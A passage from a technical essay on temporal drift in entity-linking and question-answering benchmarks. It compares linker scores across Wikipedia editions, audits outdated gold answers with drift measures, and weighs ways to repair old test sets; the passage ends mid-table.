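| AIDA/CoNLL | 1996 | 2010 | 4,485 | 61.86 | 64.13 | 66.47 | 67.78 | **68.16** | 68.14 |
| AQUAINT50 | 1998–2000 | 2007 | 727 | 64.80 | 68.18 | 68.92 | **69.07** | 67.30 | 66.86 |
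| IITB | 2008 | 2008 | 12,099 | **49.76** | 49.43 | 49.50 | 47.78 | 46.60 | 47.60 |
| MSNBC | 2007 | 2006 | 747 | 65.30 | **65.86** | 65.67 | 63.82 | 64.56 | 65.67 |

João's text gives a range of 64.13% to 68.16% for AIDA/CoNLL, but the table has a lower score of 61.86% for the 2006 edition. The full range is therefore 6.3 points, the largest of the five.

ACE2004 is the only test set on which the linker scores highest with the Wikipedia edition from the year of annotation. The AIDA/CoNLL answers date from 2010, but the linker scored 1.69 points higher with the 2014 edition than with the 2010 one. Scores on AQUAINT50 peak with an edition from about five years after annotation, those on MSNBC with one from about two years after, and those on IITB with one from more than a year before. The date of the texts doesn't predict the best edition any better, since three of the sets contain news from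 2000 or earlier, before Wikipedia existed.

Part of the rise on AIDA/CoNLL probably comes from coverage. The 2006 edition has 33,531 names that occur at least 100 times, and the 2016 edition has 161,264, so the later linker could link many more names. But coverage grew for every test set, and the score still fell on IITB, a collection of web pages.

Some of these differences are small when counted in mentions. ACE2004 has 257 mentions, so its 5.4-point range amounts to at most 14, and fewer if João's filter removed any of the 257. MSNBC's range is about 15 mentions, and AQUAINT50's two best editions differ by one. News stories also repeat names, so one new top entity can change several answers. The larger sets provide firmer evidence, with ranges of roughly 280 mentions for AIDA/CoNLL and 380 for IITB, but their scores are higher at opposite ends of the decade.

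A knowledge base edition from the year the test documents were annotated is a sensible default, but it may not be the best choice. Using the same edition for every linker matters more than finding the ideal one.

### What changes behind a name

João also found that, of the 31,123 names that passed the threshold in both the 2006 and the 2016 edition, 9.44% (about 2,900) had a different most frequent target in 2016. These made up 15.36% of the names with more than one possible target.

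In some of these cases, only the page title changed. "Hillary Clinton" most often led to a page called "Hillary Rodham Clinton" in 2006 and to one called "Hillary Clinton" in 2016, but both titles refer to the same person. João does not describe matching old titles to new ones, so 15.36% may overstate how often the entity changed.

In other cases, a different entity became the most frequent target. "Kirk" most often linked to James T. Kirk of *Star Trek* in 2006 and to Andy Kirk, a footballer, in 2016. Wikipedia's gain of many football articles, which often list players by surname, seems a more likely explanation than the footballer having become more famous than the starship captain. The prior measures how Wikipedia's editors link a name, which may differ from what a journalist means by it.

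A name can also become ambiguous. "Al Capone" had one possible target in 2006, the gangster. By 2016 the possible targets also included a film, a song and other people of that name. The top choice may stay the same, but a linker has more wrong targets it could pick.

The targets ranked below the top choice changed even more. João compared lists of the five most frequent targets for 18,727 ambiguous names. The average difference was 0.59, on a scale from 0 (identical lists) to 1 (completely different lists). For "Watson", the 2006 list began with Sherlock Holmes's companion and the biologist James D. Watson, while the 2016 list was IBM's computer followed by four footballers. This matters for the many linkers that use the prior to choose a short list of candidates before processing the text.

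### Linkers that read the context

Full linkers also use the words around a name, which can correct a misleading prior. They may still depend on the Wikipedia edition, as Ong, Shavarani and Sarkar found in *Unified Examination of Entity Linking in Absence of Candidate Sets* (2024), which ran published linkers under one testing program. One of these linkers, REL, came in two versions, built from the 2014 and 2019 editions of Wikipedia. Ong and colleagues tested both on AIDA's news stories from 1996 and on a set of stories from 2020. The scores are F1 because the linkers also had to find the names.

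| | News of 1996 | News of 2020 |
|---|---|---|
| REL with 2014 Wikipedia | 82.53 | 71.69 |
| REL with 2019 Wikipedia | 80.10 | 73.54 |

The linker scores 2.4 points higher with the older Wikipedia edition on the 1996 news stories, and 1.9 points higher with the newer edition on the recent ones. A researcher who used only the 1996 stories would conclude that updating Wikipedia made the linker worse. The newer stories contain 924 entities that the AIDA data lacked, and a 2014 edition cannot have pages for people and events that became notable later. The comparison covers only one linker, but it is direct evidence for matching the knowledge base to the documents.

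### Ten years of Wikipedia, ten training years

A trained linker depends on the dates of both the knowledge base it searches and the examples it learned from. *TempEL* (Zaporojets, Kaffee and colleagues, 2023) introduced a dataset that can separate these two effects. It has ten yearly snapshots of English Wikipedia, from 1 January 2013 to 1 January 2022. Each snapshot uses the version of each page that lasted longest during the preceding December, which keeps out most vandalism.

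The test mentions are Wikipedia's own links, and the gold answer for each is the page it links to. Each year's gold answers come from that year's Wikipedia, so outdated answers cannot explain a fall in scores. Zaporojets and colleagues removed every mention whose correct entity was also its most frequent target, so a linker that always chose the most frequent target would get all the remaining mentions wrong.

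The test set for each yearly snapshot contains 46,765 mentions of 10,000 continual entities, which exist in all ten years, and 1,450 mentions of 373 new entities, which first appear in that snapshot.

Zaporojets and colleagues trained a separate copy of one model on each year's data and tested each copy on all ten years. The model is the first stage of a linker called BLINK. It converts mentions (names in context) and entity descriptions into vectors and returns the 64 entities whose vectors are closest to the mention's. Accuracy@64 is the percentage of mentions for which the right entity is among those 64, so it measures the quality of this shortlist, not BLINK's final choice. The table shows selected accuracy@64 results.

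| Training year | Continual entities, 2013 test | Continual entities, 2022 test | New entities, 2021 test |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2013 | 78.5 | 75.0 | 68.8 |
| 2016 | 78.9 | 75.5 | 71.8 |
| 2019 | 79.5 | 76.5 | 73.4 |
| 2021 | 78.8 | 75.7 | 76.1 |
| 2022 | 79.0 | 76.0 | 73.2 |

On continual entities, all ten copies score 2.9 to 3.5 points lower on the 2022 test than on the 2013 test. The copy trained on 2022 data drops by 3.0 points, so old training data cannot be the main cause. In the additive model, this is almost purely a date effect.

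The training year makes much less difference. On the 2022 test, all ten copies score between 75.0% and 76.5%. The 2013 copy scores lowest and the 2019 copy scores highest, above the 2022 copy. Retraining on newer data gains at most 1.5 points, and some of that may be chance variation between training runs.

Zaporojets and colleagues suggest that the 3-point fall comes from the growth of Wikipedia. As entries are added, more of them resemble one another, and the right one is more likely to drop out of the top 64. They found that the descriptions of the 64 returned entities became more alike over the years. The explanation is plausible, but they did not test it by holding the number of entries fixed. The wording around the links changed more than the descriptions did, and they left the effect of that change for future work.

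On the new entities of 2021, however, the copy trained on 2013 data scored 68.8% and the copy trained on 2021 data scored 76.1%, a gap of 7.3 points, or about 106 mentions. Entities related to COVID-19 made up 24% of the new entities in the 2021 snapshot and 30% of the mentions. Copies trained on other years scored up to 14 points lower on these entities than on the other new ones. Training on 2021 data removed most of that difference.

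Most new entities don't require fresh knowledge. Zaporojets and colleagues examined 100 of them and found that about 68 were new instances of recurring events, such as the 2018 BNP Paribas Open, and about 22 came from existing pages. This probably explains why new entities were usually easier to link than continual ones, with scores around 90% on the 2013 test.

Two details limit what the 2021 result can show. First, the training data for each year apparently cover the same new entities as the test, with different wordings of the names, so the 2021 copy had already been trained on the entities in its test. The 2022 copy had not, because its training data consist of continual entities and those new in 2022. It scored only 73.2%, so later training data are not enough if they omit the tested entities. Second, all ten copies started from BERT, a language model trained on a 2018 Wikipedia, so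 the "2013" copy was not limited to information available in 2013.

Zaporojets and colleagues also report a drop of up to 17.9 points for new entities over the years. The new entities of 2013 and 2021 are different test items, so this drop is not strictly temporal drift. The 3-point fall on continual entities, by contrast, is measured on the same 10,000 entities throughout.

Other linker designs may age differently from BLINK. *TIGER* (2024) describes a linker that also uses the relations between entities and tests it on an extension of TempEL covering 2019 to 2022. The linker outperformed the previous best system by 16.24% when the training data were one year older than the test data and by 20.93% when they were three years older. If the lead also grows with the age of the training data elsewhere, a comparison that uses only recent training data will understate the linker's advantage when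 that data is older.

### The versions behind published scores

AIDA is the most widely used test set for entity linking, and researchers often rank linkers by their scores on its test part, AIDA-B. These linkers use Wikipedia editions from many different years. *ZELDA* (Milich and Akbik, 2023) collects the details behind the published scores, and the table gives some of them under the paper's names for the systems. All the systems in the table except AYOOLA were also trained on AIDA's training stories.

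| System | Wikipedia edition | Entities to choose from | Candidate list | Accuracy on AIDA-B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BROSCHEIT | June 2017 | 500,000 | None | 87.9 |
| LUKE | December 2018 | 128,000 | Ganea and Hofmann | 95.0 |
| LUKE | December 2018 | 128,000 | Pershina | 97.1 |
| FEVRY | April 2019 | 5.7 million | Hoffart, plus its own | 92.5 |
| FEVRY | April 2019 | 5.7 million | Pershina, plus its own | 96.7 |
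| GENRE | May 2019 | 1.5 million | Ganea and Hofmann | 93.3 |
| BOOTLEG | November 2019 | 3.3 million | Pershina, plus its own | 96.7 |
| AYOOLA | July 2021 | 6.2 million | Ganea and Hofmann | 90.4 |

A candidate list gives the possible entities for each name, so the linker does not have to consider the whole knowledge base. The list Pershina compiled suits AIDA-B unusually well because it nearly always includes the right entity and few others. Switching to it raised FEVRY's score by 4.2 points and LUKE's by 2.1.

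LUKE's best score is 0.4 points above FEVRY's, but FEVRY chooses among 45 times as many entities, so the scores don't show which method is better. The table also doesn't isolate the effect of the Wikipedia date, because the number of entities, the candidate list and the amount of training text vary along with it.

Agarwal and Bikel (2020), in *Entity Linking via Dual and Cross-Attention Encoders*, tried to hold the number of entities fixed when comparing linkers on TACKBP-2010, which has 1,020 test mentions. They grouped earlier systems into those with roughly 800,000 to 1 million entities and those with 5 to 5.7 million, then ran both their own linker and the simpler system it builds on at each size.

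| | 818,000 entities | 5.7 million entities |
|---|---|---|
| Agarwal and Bikel's linker | 92.05 | 88.42 |
| The simpler system | 88.62 | 86.86 |
| Lead | 3.43 | 1.56 |

The larger knowledge base lowers both scores, which supports Zaporojets and colleagues' explanation for the fall on continual entities. It also cuts the lead by more than half, from about 35 mentions to 16. The number of entities therefore affects the comparison between two linkers as well as their scores.

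Agarwal and Bikel acknowledge that the control was imperfect. Another system scored 89.10% with the July 2016 Wikipedia, slightly above their 88.42%, but that edition had about 5 million entities and theirs had 5.7 million. The small knowledge base was an old reference list, and about 120,000 of its 818,000 entries did not exist in their 2018 Wikipedia, so they replaced those with 120,000 entries chosen at random.

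Adding random entries restores the size of the knowledge base but perhaps not the difficulty of the task, because few of them will share a name with anything in the test. Agarwal and Bikel give the example of "James Love", a name in the AIDA stories. Wikipedia gained a page on an NGO director of that name in 2006, on a Kentucky politician in 2007 and on a musician in 2016. The two later pages made this mention harder to link. Adding pages with unrelated names, however many, would not have. Matching the edition, rather than only the number of entries, controls for such namesakes.

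### Repairing an old test set

If the linkers must use a newer knowledge base than the annotators did, the gold answers need repairs. The first is to map old entry names to new ones, because until then a renamed entry looks like a deleted one.

Gold answers can be updated to follow entries that a database has renamed or merged, as *BELB* (Garda, Weber-Genzel et al., 2023) did for 11 biomedical test sets. In one of them, the gold answer for the gene name "MDS1" is entry 4197 of the NCBI Gene database. The database later replaced that entry with 2122, so a linker using a current copy would return 2122 and be marked wrong. Some databases publish a history of such changes, which *BELB* used to update the answers.

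The share of affected mentions varies widely between test sets. In Linnaeus, a test set of species names, 51 of 1,430 mentions (3.57%) had a replaced label. In NLM-Gene, a test set of gene mentions, only one of 2,729 labels had been replaced. On Linnaeus, a perfect linker using the current database would score 96.43% against the old labels, compared with 100% if it used the old database.

The mapping should cover the linkers' output as well as the gold answers, because some systems come with an old knowledge base that users can't easily replace. For Wikipedia, it helps to store a permanent identifier instead of the page title. Wikidata, a database that accompanies Wikipedia, gives each item an identifier that does not depend on its name in any language. The *Survey on English Entity Linking on Wikidata* gives the example of the composer Ennio Morricone, whose identifier is Q23848.

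Mapping old identifiers to current ones hides the problems an outdated system causes its users. A linker that returns 4197 gets full credit, although its user will not find a current entry under that number. Mapping can also make a test easier, because confusing two entries no longer counts as an error once they have merged. If one entry has split into several, a mapping table cannot determine which new entry is correct, so an annotator has to reread the text.

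Evaluators can drop or flag test mentions whose gold entry is no longer in the knowledge base. Garda and colleagues removed them. The largest loss was in the chemical part of the BC5CDR test set, where 243 of 5,334 mentions (4.56%) had no valid entry. Time may not be the only cause, because the original answers came from a broad medical vocabulary and Garda and colleagues linked them to a narrower one that leaves out general classes of chemicals.

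The opposite problem occurs when a knowledge base gains an entry after a test set is annotated. Annotators mark a mention as NIL if its entity has no entry at the time. In *Improving Named Entity Linking Corpora Quality*, Weichselbraun, Braşoveanu and colleagues (2019) looked up the NIL mentions from two news collections in a newer version of DBpedia, a database drawn from Wikipedia. They estimate that the number of true NIL mentions had fallen from 230 to 175 in Reuters128 and from 554 to 465 in MeanTime. For example, Avondale Mills, mentioned in a Reuters story, had since gained an entry. A linker that links the mention to that entry is correct but is marked wrong under the old annotations.

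If the 89 changed mentions in MeanTime stay as they are, linkers that use a newer knowledge base unfairly lose points on about a tenth of its 853 annotations. Deleting obsolete mentions avoids this, but the scores then cover only the more stable part of the test set. Flagging them is safer because researchers can then report scores both with and without them.

João's rule of counting only entities present in every edition makes scores from different editions comparable. But it also leaves a real disadvantage of old editions out of the score, since a linker with no page for a new company gives its user a wrong answer. A second score for the excluded entities would measure this disadvantage.

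A single average over TempEL's test mentions can hide a large difference on new entities. On the 2021 test, a model trained on 2021 data leads the same model trained on 2013 data by 0.7 points on continual entities and 7.3 points on new ones. Only 3% of TempEL's test mentions are of new entities, so the combined lead would be about 0.9 points. For someone monitoring the news during a pandemic, the 7.3-point lead on new entities would be more relevant.

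Comparisons should fix the candidate list, because a list compiled for one test set can fail badly on later documents. Ong and colleagues tested a linker called SpEL with Pershina's list and without any list. On the 1996 stories, the list raised SpEL's F1 from 82.25 to 85.22. On the 2020 stories, it lowered F1 from 77.54 to 46.98. A ranking of linkers that use this list on AIDA is therefore a poor guide to their performance on current news.

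Milich and Akbik's benchmark, ZELDA, gives every linker the same training text, the same 822,000 entities and the same general-purpose candidate lists. It updates the answers of all its test sets, including AIDA-B, to the Wikipedia of October 2022. When they retrained three systems under these conditions, GENRE averaged 77.2% accuracy, FEVRY 72.7% and LUKE 71.0%. They stress that this ranking differs starkly from the published one on AIDA-B.

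However, the average covers nine test sets. On AIDA-B alone, LUKE still leads with 81.2%, followed by FEVRY with 79.5% and GENRE with 78.6%, the same order as in the best published scores. Most of the change in ranking therefore seems to come from testing on more kinds of text rather than from equal conditions. Milich and Akbik also warn that they used smaller models and did not tune the settings, so the order could change again.

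Fixed candidate lists limit how high a linker can score. ZELDA's lists include the right entity for 91.1% of the mentions in AIDA-B, so no linker that relies on them can score above that. Fixed lists also hide any difference in how well linkers find candidates in a growing knowledge base, which a buyer may want to know. Running each linker once with the common list and once with its own method of finding candidates would reveal both the effect of the limit and any such difference.

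Once someone has updated the answers in AIDA-B, the name no longer identifies a single test. Weichselbraun and colleagues recommend publishing each revision as a separate version with its own permanent identifier. A small file should record the revision's date, the people responsible, the version it derives from and whether it is ready for official use. Their sample entry also includes the knowledge base's date in the file name.

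Their diagram of common revisions puts the update to a newer knowledge base in one version and the correction of annotation mistakes in the next. Their sample entry, however, combines an update and corrections in a single version. Separate versions are better for studying how dates affect scores. If one revision does both, nobody can tell whether a linker gained points from the newer knowledge base or from the corrected annotations.

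Versions also have a drawback, because each one splits the published results further. A score on the 2022 answers is not comparable with one on the 2010 answers, so someone has to run at least a few linkers on both versions to connect them. Weichselbraun and colleagues would have the testing software run every linker on all available versions automatically.

### Linking with language models

Newer linkers often use a retriever to shortlist candidates and a large language model to choose among them, based on the text and the candidates' descriptions. The model doesn't have to be trained on the entries, so in principle a new edition of the knowledge base requires only a new index. *LELA* (Haffoudhi, Suchanek and Holzenberger, 2026) describes one such system, which works with different knowledge bases without further training.

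The retriever can also work without training. In *Select, Don't Train*, Polat, Daza and colleagues (2026) paired language models with several retrievers and tested them on ZELDA. The strongest earlier system of its kind scored 82.3. A language model with BM25 keyword search reached 86.3, and with the earlier system's trained retriever it reached 88.5. Polat and colleagues argue that the 2.2-point gain may not justify the effort of maintaining a trained retriever as the knowledge base changes.

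That argument is reasonable, but they did not test it by changing the knowledge base. A direct test would run both retrievers on a series of dated editions like TempEL's, without updating the trained one. Their third retriever was Wikipedia's live search, which has no fixed edition, so its results depend on the day of the run. The Wikidata survey notes that researchers prefer full dumps to live access because dumps let others repeat the work.

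Language models can also decline to choose, which is useful if the right entry is missing from the shortlist. Polat and colleagues introduced a score that rewards this:

$$F1_{\text{abs}} = \frac{TP + TA}{TP + TA + \tfrac{1}{2}(FP + FA + FN)}$$

$TP$ counts correct links, and $TA$ counts the cases where the model correctly chose no entry because the right one was not on the shortlist. $FA$ counts the cases where the model chose no entry even though the right one was on the shortlist. $FP$ counts wrong choices made when the right entry was on the shortlist, and $FN$ counts those made when it was missing. By this measure, the BM25 system scores 90.7 instead of 86.3.

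In comparisons across dates, this measure can reward a system for using an outdated index. If a retriever with a very old index never found the right entry and the model always refused to answer, $TA$ would equal the number of mentions and the score would be perfect. A fair comparison therefore also needs the ordinary score, which counts every refusal as an error.

Rankings can also depend on how well each system recognises mentions that have no entry in the knowledge base. Haffoudhi and colleagues tested LELA on job skills, using a taxonomy that had no entry for 813 of the 1,824 test mentions. With the language model Magistral, LELA linked 43.92% of the mentions that had an entry but recognised only 5.41% of those that had none. With Qwen3-30B-A3B and a different retriever, it linked 39.56% and recognised 39.11%. Across all mentions, the Qwen version scored 39.36% and the Magistral version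 26.75%.

If $p$ is the share of mentions without an entry, the two overall scores are equal when

$$43.92(1-p) + 5.41p = 39.56(1-p) + 39.11p$$

which gives $p \approx 0.11$. Magistral would come first on a test where fewer than about 11% of the mentions lack an entry, and Qwen on any other. The threshold is only approximate, because the confidence intervals for the mentions with an entry overlap.

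Age did not cause the gaps in this taxonomy, but a frozen knowledge base develops the same kind of gaps as documents get newer. The two systems could then swap ranks even though neither had changed. Reporting accuracy separately for mentions with and without an entry lets readers work out the ranking for their own documents.

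## Checking whether the gold answers are still true

In entity linking, gold answers go out of date when the knowledge base changes. In question answering they also go out of date when the world changes, even if every system uses the same corpus. Anyone who compares systems on an old question set therefore has to check its answers and decide what to do with those that are no longer true.

### An audit in three steps

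In a study presented at the EACL conference in March 2026, Jiang and colleagues audited five question sets often used to test language models on facts: TriviaQA, BoolQ, Natural Questions, TruthfulQA and SelfAware. They scored eight models released between July 2023 and September 2024 against both the old and the current answers.

To find the time-sensitive questions, Jiang and colleagues asked the language model Qwen2.5-14B three times whether each question has a verifiable answer that can change, and took the majority answer. Three people labelled 150 questions as a check. The model found all the time-sensitive questions in this sample and classified 90% of the sample correctly. Its F1 of 0.909 implies that about one in six of the questions it flagged was not time-sensitive.

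To find the current answer to each question, a program searched Wikipedia on 18 and 19 July 2025, and GPT-4o-mini extracted the answer from the text. If Wikipedia had nothing suitable, Qwen2.5-14B broke the question into smaller ones, searched the web up to 15 times and worked out an answer from the results. Running this process on the 798 time-sensitive questions in Natural Questions cost $49.53, about six cents each.

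A language model judged whether the gold answer stated the same fact as the current one, and whether each tested model's answer stated the same fact as either of them. Human checkers agreed with 97% of the verdicts they reviewed.

### Three measures

Let $N$ be the number of time-sensitive questions. For question $i$, let $y_i$ be the gold answer, $y_i^*$ the current answer and $\hat{y}_i$ the model's answer. The symbol $\mathbb{1}[\cdot]$ is 1 if the statement in brackets is true and 0 otherwise.

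The Dataset Drift Score is the share of time-sensitive questions whose gold answer differs from the current one. It does not depend on any tested model:

$$\text{DDS} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\mathbb{1}[y_i \neq y_i^*]$$

The Evaluation Misleading Rate is the share on which a model gives the current answer and the benchmark marks it wrong:

$$\text{EMR} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\mathbb{1}[\hat{y}_i = y_i^* \text{ and } \hat{y}_i \neq y_i]$$

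The Temporal Alignment Gap is the model's accuracy on the current answers minus its accuracy on the gold answers:

$$\text{TAG} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\big(\mathbb{1}[\hat{y}_i = y_i^*] - \mathbb{1}[\hat{y}_i = y_i]\big)$$

Answering "India" to SelfAware's question about the most populous country adds to a model's misleading rate (EMR). EMR does not count the undeserved point a model gets for the outdated answer, "China". If $U$ is the share of such points, then TAG = EMR − $U$. The gap (TAG) is therefore the better measure of how much an outdated benchmark helps or harms a model overall.

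| Benchmark | Questions | Time-sensitive | Reported drift (DDS) | Misleading rate across the eight models |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TriviaQA | 11,313 | 2.22% | 37.05% | 9.2–19.9% |
| BoolQ | 3,270 | 13.76% | 63.78% | 7.6–17.1% |
| Natural Questions | 7,830 | 10.19% | 24.19% | 9.5–24.1% |
| TruthfulQA | 817 | 19.58% | 36.88% | 8.1–23.1% |
| SelfAware | 2,475 | 11.15% | 28.26% | 10.5–22.5% |

The gap is positive in 28 of the 40 combinations of model and benchmark, so the models' answers usually agree more with current facts than with the gold answers. On Natural Questions, the gap ranges from −4.0 points for Llama-3-8B to 13.0 for GPT-4o-mini, which means that scoring against the outdated answers overstates Llama-3-8B's accuracy and understates GPT-4o-mini's.

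### Two drift figures that do not add up

Reported drift ranges from 24.19% to 63.78% of the time-sensitive questions, and both figures are doubtful. The higher one is for BoolQ, whose answers are all yes or no. If it were correct, reversing every gold answer would make the time-sensitive part of the benchmark more accurate.

BoolQ's reported drift can be checked against the other published figures. If the gold answer to a yes/no question differs from the current one, a model that answers yes or no must match exactly one of them. If the two are the same, the model matches both or neither. The share of questions on which a model matches exactly one should therefore equal the drift. That share is EMR + $U$, or 2 × EMR − TAG, which on BoolQ is 29.8% for GPT-4o-mini (2 × 17.11 − 4.44) and between 26.0% and 28.5% for the other seven models. BoolQ's drift is probably a little under 30%, less than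 half the reported figure.

With open-ended questions, a model's answer may match neither the original gold answer nor the updated one, so the same calculation gives only a minimum for the drift. On Natural Questions, GPT-4o-mini's results imply a drift of at least 35.1%, well above the reported 24.19%. The other three benchmarks pass the check, apart from an excess of about three questions on SelfAware that judging errors could explain.

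The cause is probably an error in the table. The two doubtful figures match Qwen2.5-14B's accuracy on the current answers for the same two benchmarks to two decimal places. The misleading rates and gaps do not depend on the drift scores, so they are unaffected. The finding that many time-sensitive answers have expired also still holds. But BoolQ, which Jiang and colleagues used as evidence that older benchmarks drift more, no longer stands out.

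### From the time-sensitive questions to the whole benchmark

All three measures cover only the time-sensitive questions, while published scores usually cover every question. Jiang and colleagues give a formula for the corrected overall accuracy:

$$a_{\text{corrected}} = a_{\text{original}} + \text{TAG} \times \frac{\text{time-sensitive questions}}{\text{all questions}}$$

The table applies it to two models on Natural Questions, where 798 of the 7,830 questions are time-sensitive.

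| | Llama-3.1-8B | Qwen2.5-14B |
|---|---|---|
| Matches the gold answer | 22.56% (180 questions) | 17.92% (143) |
| Matches the current answer | 22.68% (181) | 24.19% (193) |
| Temporal Alignment Gap | 0.12 points | 6.27 points |
| Correction on the whole benchmark | 0.01 points | 0.64 points |

On the time-sensitive questions, Llama gets 37 more right than Qwen when scored against the gold answers, but 12 fewer when scored against the current ones. This 49-question change is only 0.63 points on the whole benchmark, so it would change their overall order only if Llama had led by less than that. A single score on 7,830 questions already has a margin of error of about one point.

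The same calculation for every pair of models shows how much difference outdated answers could make on each benchmark. The middle column is the time-sensitive share multiplied by the reported drift, a method used by a reviewer of the paper by Jiang and colleagues.

| Benchmark | Outdated share of all questions | Largest change in the gap between two models |
|---|---|---|
| TriviaQA | 0.8% | 0.3 points |
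| BoolQ | 8.8% (about 4% with the recalculated drift) | 2.4 points |
| Natural Questions | 2.5% (at least 3.6% with the recalculated drift) | 1.7 points |
| TruthfulQA | 7.2% | 4.5 points |
| SelfAware | 3.2% | 1.6 points |

The reviewer argued that the paper should have stated these small shares openly. Jiang and colleagues replied that the whole-benchmark share understates the bias, because outdated answers affect only time-sensitive questions, where models regularly lose points for correct answers. The reviewer's figure is more relevant to readers of an overall ranking. On TriviaQA, outdated answers can hardly matter unless two models are almost tied. For someone choosing a model to answer questions about current affairs, the time-sensitive questions matter most, and the reversal between Llama and Qwen is more informative than the 0.63 points.

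The correction also depends on how many questions count as time-sensitive, and estimates differ. Pletenev, Marina and colleagues (2025), in *Will It Still Be True Tomorrow?*, trained a classifier to recognise questions whose answers can change and applied it to samples of 500 from six question sets. It flagged 18% of the sampled questions from Natural Questions and 6% of those from TriviaQA, compared with 10.19% and 2.22% in the other audit. If 18% is right and the gaps stay the same, Qwen gains 1.1 points on Llama instead of 0.63.

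### Errors in the audit itself

One of the three reviewers objected that every step relies on language models, with limited checking by people, and the area chair repeated the point. The weakest step is finding the current answer. Human checkers accepted 89.52% of 105 sampled answers, so about 10.5% of current answers may be wrong. A wrong current answer usually differs from the gold answer, so these errors could account for up to about 10.5 points of the drift. Of the 40 gaps between current and gold accuracy, 32 are smaller than that.

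The meaning of the 89.52% is also unclear, because Jiang and colleagues describe the check in one place as whether the answer reflects the retrieved evidence and in another as whether it is factually correct. An answer that faithfully reflects an old web page could meet the first description but not the second. They also instructed the searching model to accept information even if it was "not the most recent", so some of the current answers may be out of date.

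These errors could bias the comparison because two of the eight models helped produce the current answers. GPT-4o-mini extracted the answers found in Wikipedia, the source for 22.3% of the questions, and Qwen2.5-14B worked on the rest. If either model misreads a source in line with what it learned in training, its own answer will match the mistake. Both have high misleading rates, which Jiang and colleagues attribute to newer models having newer knowledge. That explanation may be right, but an audit using models outside the comparison would provide better evidence. The same doubt applies to Qwen's gain on Llama.

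An auditor can reduce these problems with little work by having people check every question where the found answer differs from the gold answer. For Natural Questions, that means a few hundred questions. People should also check a random sample of the questions where the two answers agree, in case both are out of date.

BoolQ raises a further difficulty because it usually supplies a passage with each question. GPT-4o-mini agreed with the current answers 4.4 points more often than with the gold answers when it had no passages, but with the gold answers 14.9 points more often when it had them. Seven of the eight models shifted toward the gold answers when given the passages. *Stale-Document Poisoning* (2026) likewise found that outdated documents can make a model wrongly answer questions it gets right without them. Jiang and colleagues conclude that old passages mislead models, but if the purpose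 is to test reading, a model should follow the passage, and the gold answer is still correct.

### Outdated answers and answers that were always wrong

A gold answer that conflicts with current facts may have been wrong all along, rather than outdated. In their reply to the reviewers, Jiang and colleagues cite a BoolQ question about whether people have to pay to use the ITV Hub, a British streaming service. The gold answer is yes, though viewers can now watch free with adverts. But the passage describes a paid option for watching without adverts, so the answer was probably wrong from the start.

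How to repair a wrong gold answer depends on whether it was always wrong or has become outdated. An answer that was always wrong penalised every system that got the question right, including those in the oldest papers, so there is no reason to keep it. An outdated answer was fair to systems evaluated while it was still correct. To tell the two apart, an auditor has to check the answer against a source from the annotation date as well as a current one.

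Gold answers in question sets built on knowledge graphs are often wrong. A knowledge graph stores facts as linked pairs, such as Peru and its president. The best known are DBpedia, Wikidata and Freebase, which stopped updating in 2016. Zhang, Jiang and colleagues (2025), in *Diagnosing and Addressing Pitfalls in KG-RAG Datasets*, had two annotators review more than 1,000 questions from 16 such sets. On average, only 57% of the answers were correct, and the figures for the two most popular sets, WebQSP and CWQ, were 52% and 49.3%.

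Some of the errors are outdated answers. One lists Ollanta Humala, who left office in 2016, as president of Peru "now", and another lists Karl Lagerfeld, who died in 2019, as the current creative director of Chanel. Other answers were never right. WebQSP gives 1984 as the year Michael Jordan returned to the NBA, but that is the year he first joined. Others are incomplete. One question asks for an American actress with notable work in a film, and the only accepted answer is Lindsay Lohan.

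Zhang and colleagues do not report how many errors fall into each group, so the 43% rate of faulty answers does not measure drift. Their table suggests that age is not the main cause. Only 45% of the answers in Dynamic-KGQA, a 2025 test set, were correct in an audit that same year, when few could have expired. In FreeBaseQA, from 2019, 98.7% were correct.

In *From Small to Large*, Nananukul and Kejriwal (2026) used models to audit four medical question sets and counted each type of problem. The audit covered 445 questions on which leading models disagreed, 107 that all twelve models missed and 60 that all twelve got right. After a second review, 125 flags remained: 63 ambiguous questions, 37 with a defensible alternative answer, 22 with a wrong answer and only 3 with an outdated one. Clinicians have yet to confirm the flags. Still, an auditor who labelled all the flagged questions "outdated"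 would have been wrong about most of them.

Companies that run such systems also have a reason to separate stale facts from wrong ones, since wrong facts need to be corrected, while facts that go stale need scheduled updates. *Comprehensive Evaluation for a Large Scale Knowledge Graph Question Answering Service* (2025) describes a dashboard that measures accuracy and freshness separately. Annotators reassess the time-sensitive facts every month.

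### Re-running the stored queries

Many knowledge-graph question sets store a database query with each question. Rerunning the query on a newer graph can update the answer, but it can also fail in several ways.

A question's stored query may return nothing when it is rerun on newer data. *Modern Baselines for SPARQL Semantic Parsing* (2022) ran the stored queries of LC-QuAD 2.0 on a Wikidata snapshot from 13 October 2021. Only 4,211 of the 6,046 test questions still produced a valid response, so the researchers dropped the other 30%. An empty result doesn't show that the fact has changed, since Wikidata's editors may only have changed how they record it. The filter also keeps every question whose query now returns a different answer.

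Using the original graph would avoid the problem, but it was no longer online. *GETT-QA* (2023) reports the same difficulty with a later snapshot. For a comparison with an earlier system, it needed the Wikidata snapshot of 20 April 2021, but neither Wikidata nor the earlier researchers still had the file. It used the same 4,921 test questions on a different snapshot. Scores labelled "LC-QuAD 2.0" can therefore come from 6,046, 4,921 or 4,211 questions and from at least three versions of Wikidata.

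Re-running the gold queries can even change the gold answers from one day to the next. Fitch (2026), in *Natural Language Knowledge Graph Query Execution*, examined DBLP-QuAD 2.0, a set of questions about computer science publications. Of its 1,000 test queries, 998 ask for a limited number of results, usually ten, and 723 of those do not specify an order, so the database can return any matching results up to the limit. The same system scored between 52.1% and 52.9% over five runs when Fitch re-ran the queries for each evaluation, and 57.6% when Fitch ran them once and stored the results.

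Fitch then repaired faulty queries and rewrote the questions, and the system reached 89.9%. Fitch warns that this score is not directly comparable with scores on the old version. Because the intermediate step only froze the answers, its result shows that about 5 of the 37 points came from freezing and the rest from the other repairs.

Moving a question set from one knowledge graph to another raises similar problems. *Fine-tuned LLMs Know More, Hallucinate Less* (2023) reports that a tool converted about 60% of WebQSP from Freebase to Wikidata and that one of the paper's authors converted the rest by hand. *Facts as Experts* (2020) instead kept the full set and added a reduced one with only the questions that Wikidata can answer. Later researchers can then compare their scores on the full set and see how much the missing facts matter.

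### Four ways to repair a question

An auditor who finds an outdated answer can update it, add a date to the question, store several dated answers, or remove the question. These options differ in what the new score measures and in whether older scores remain usable.

| Repair | What the score then measures | Comparison with older published scores |
|---|---|---|
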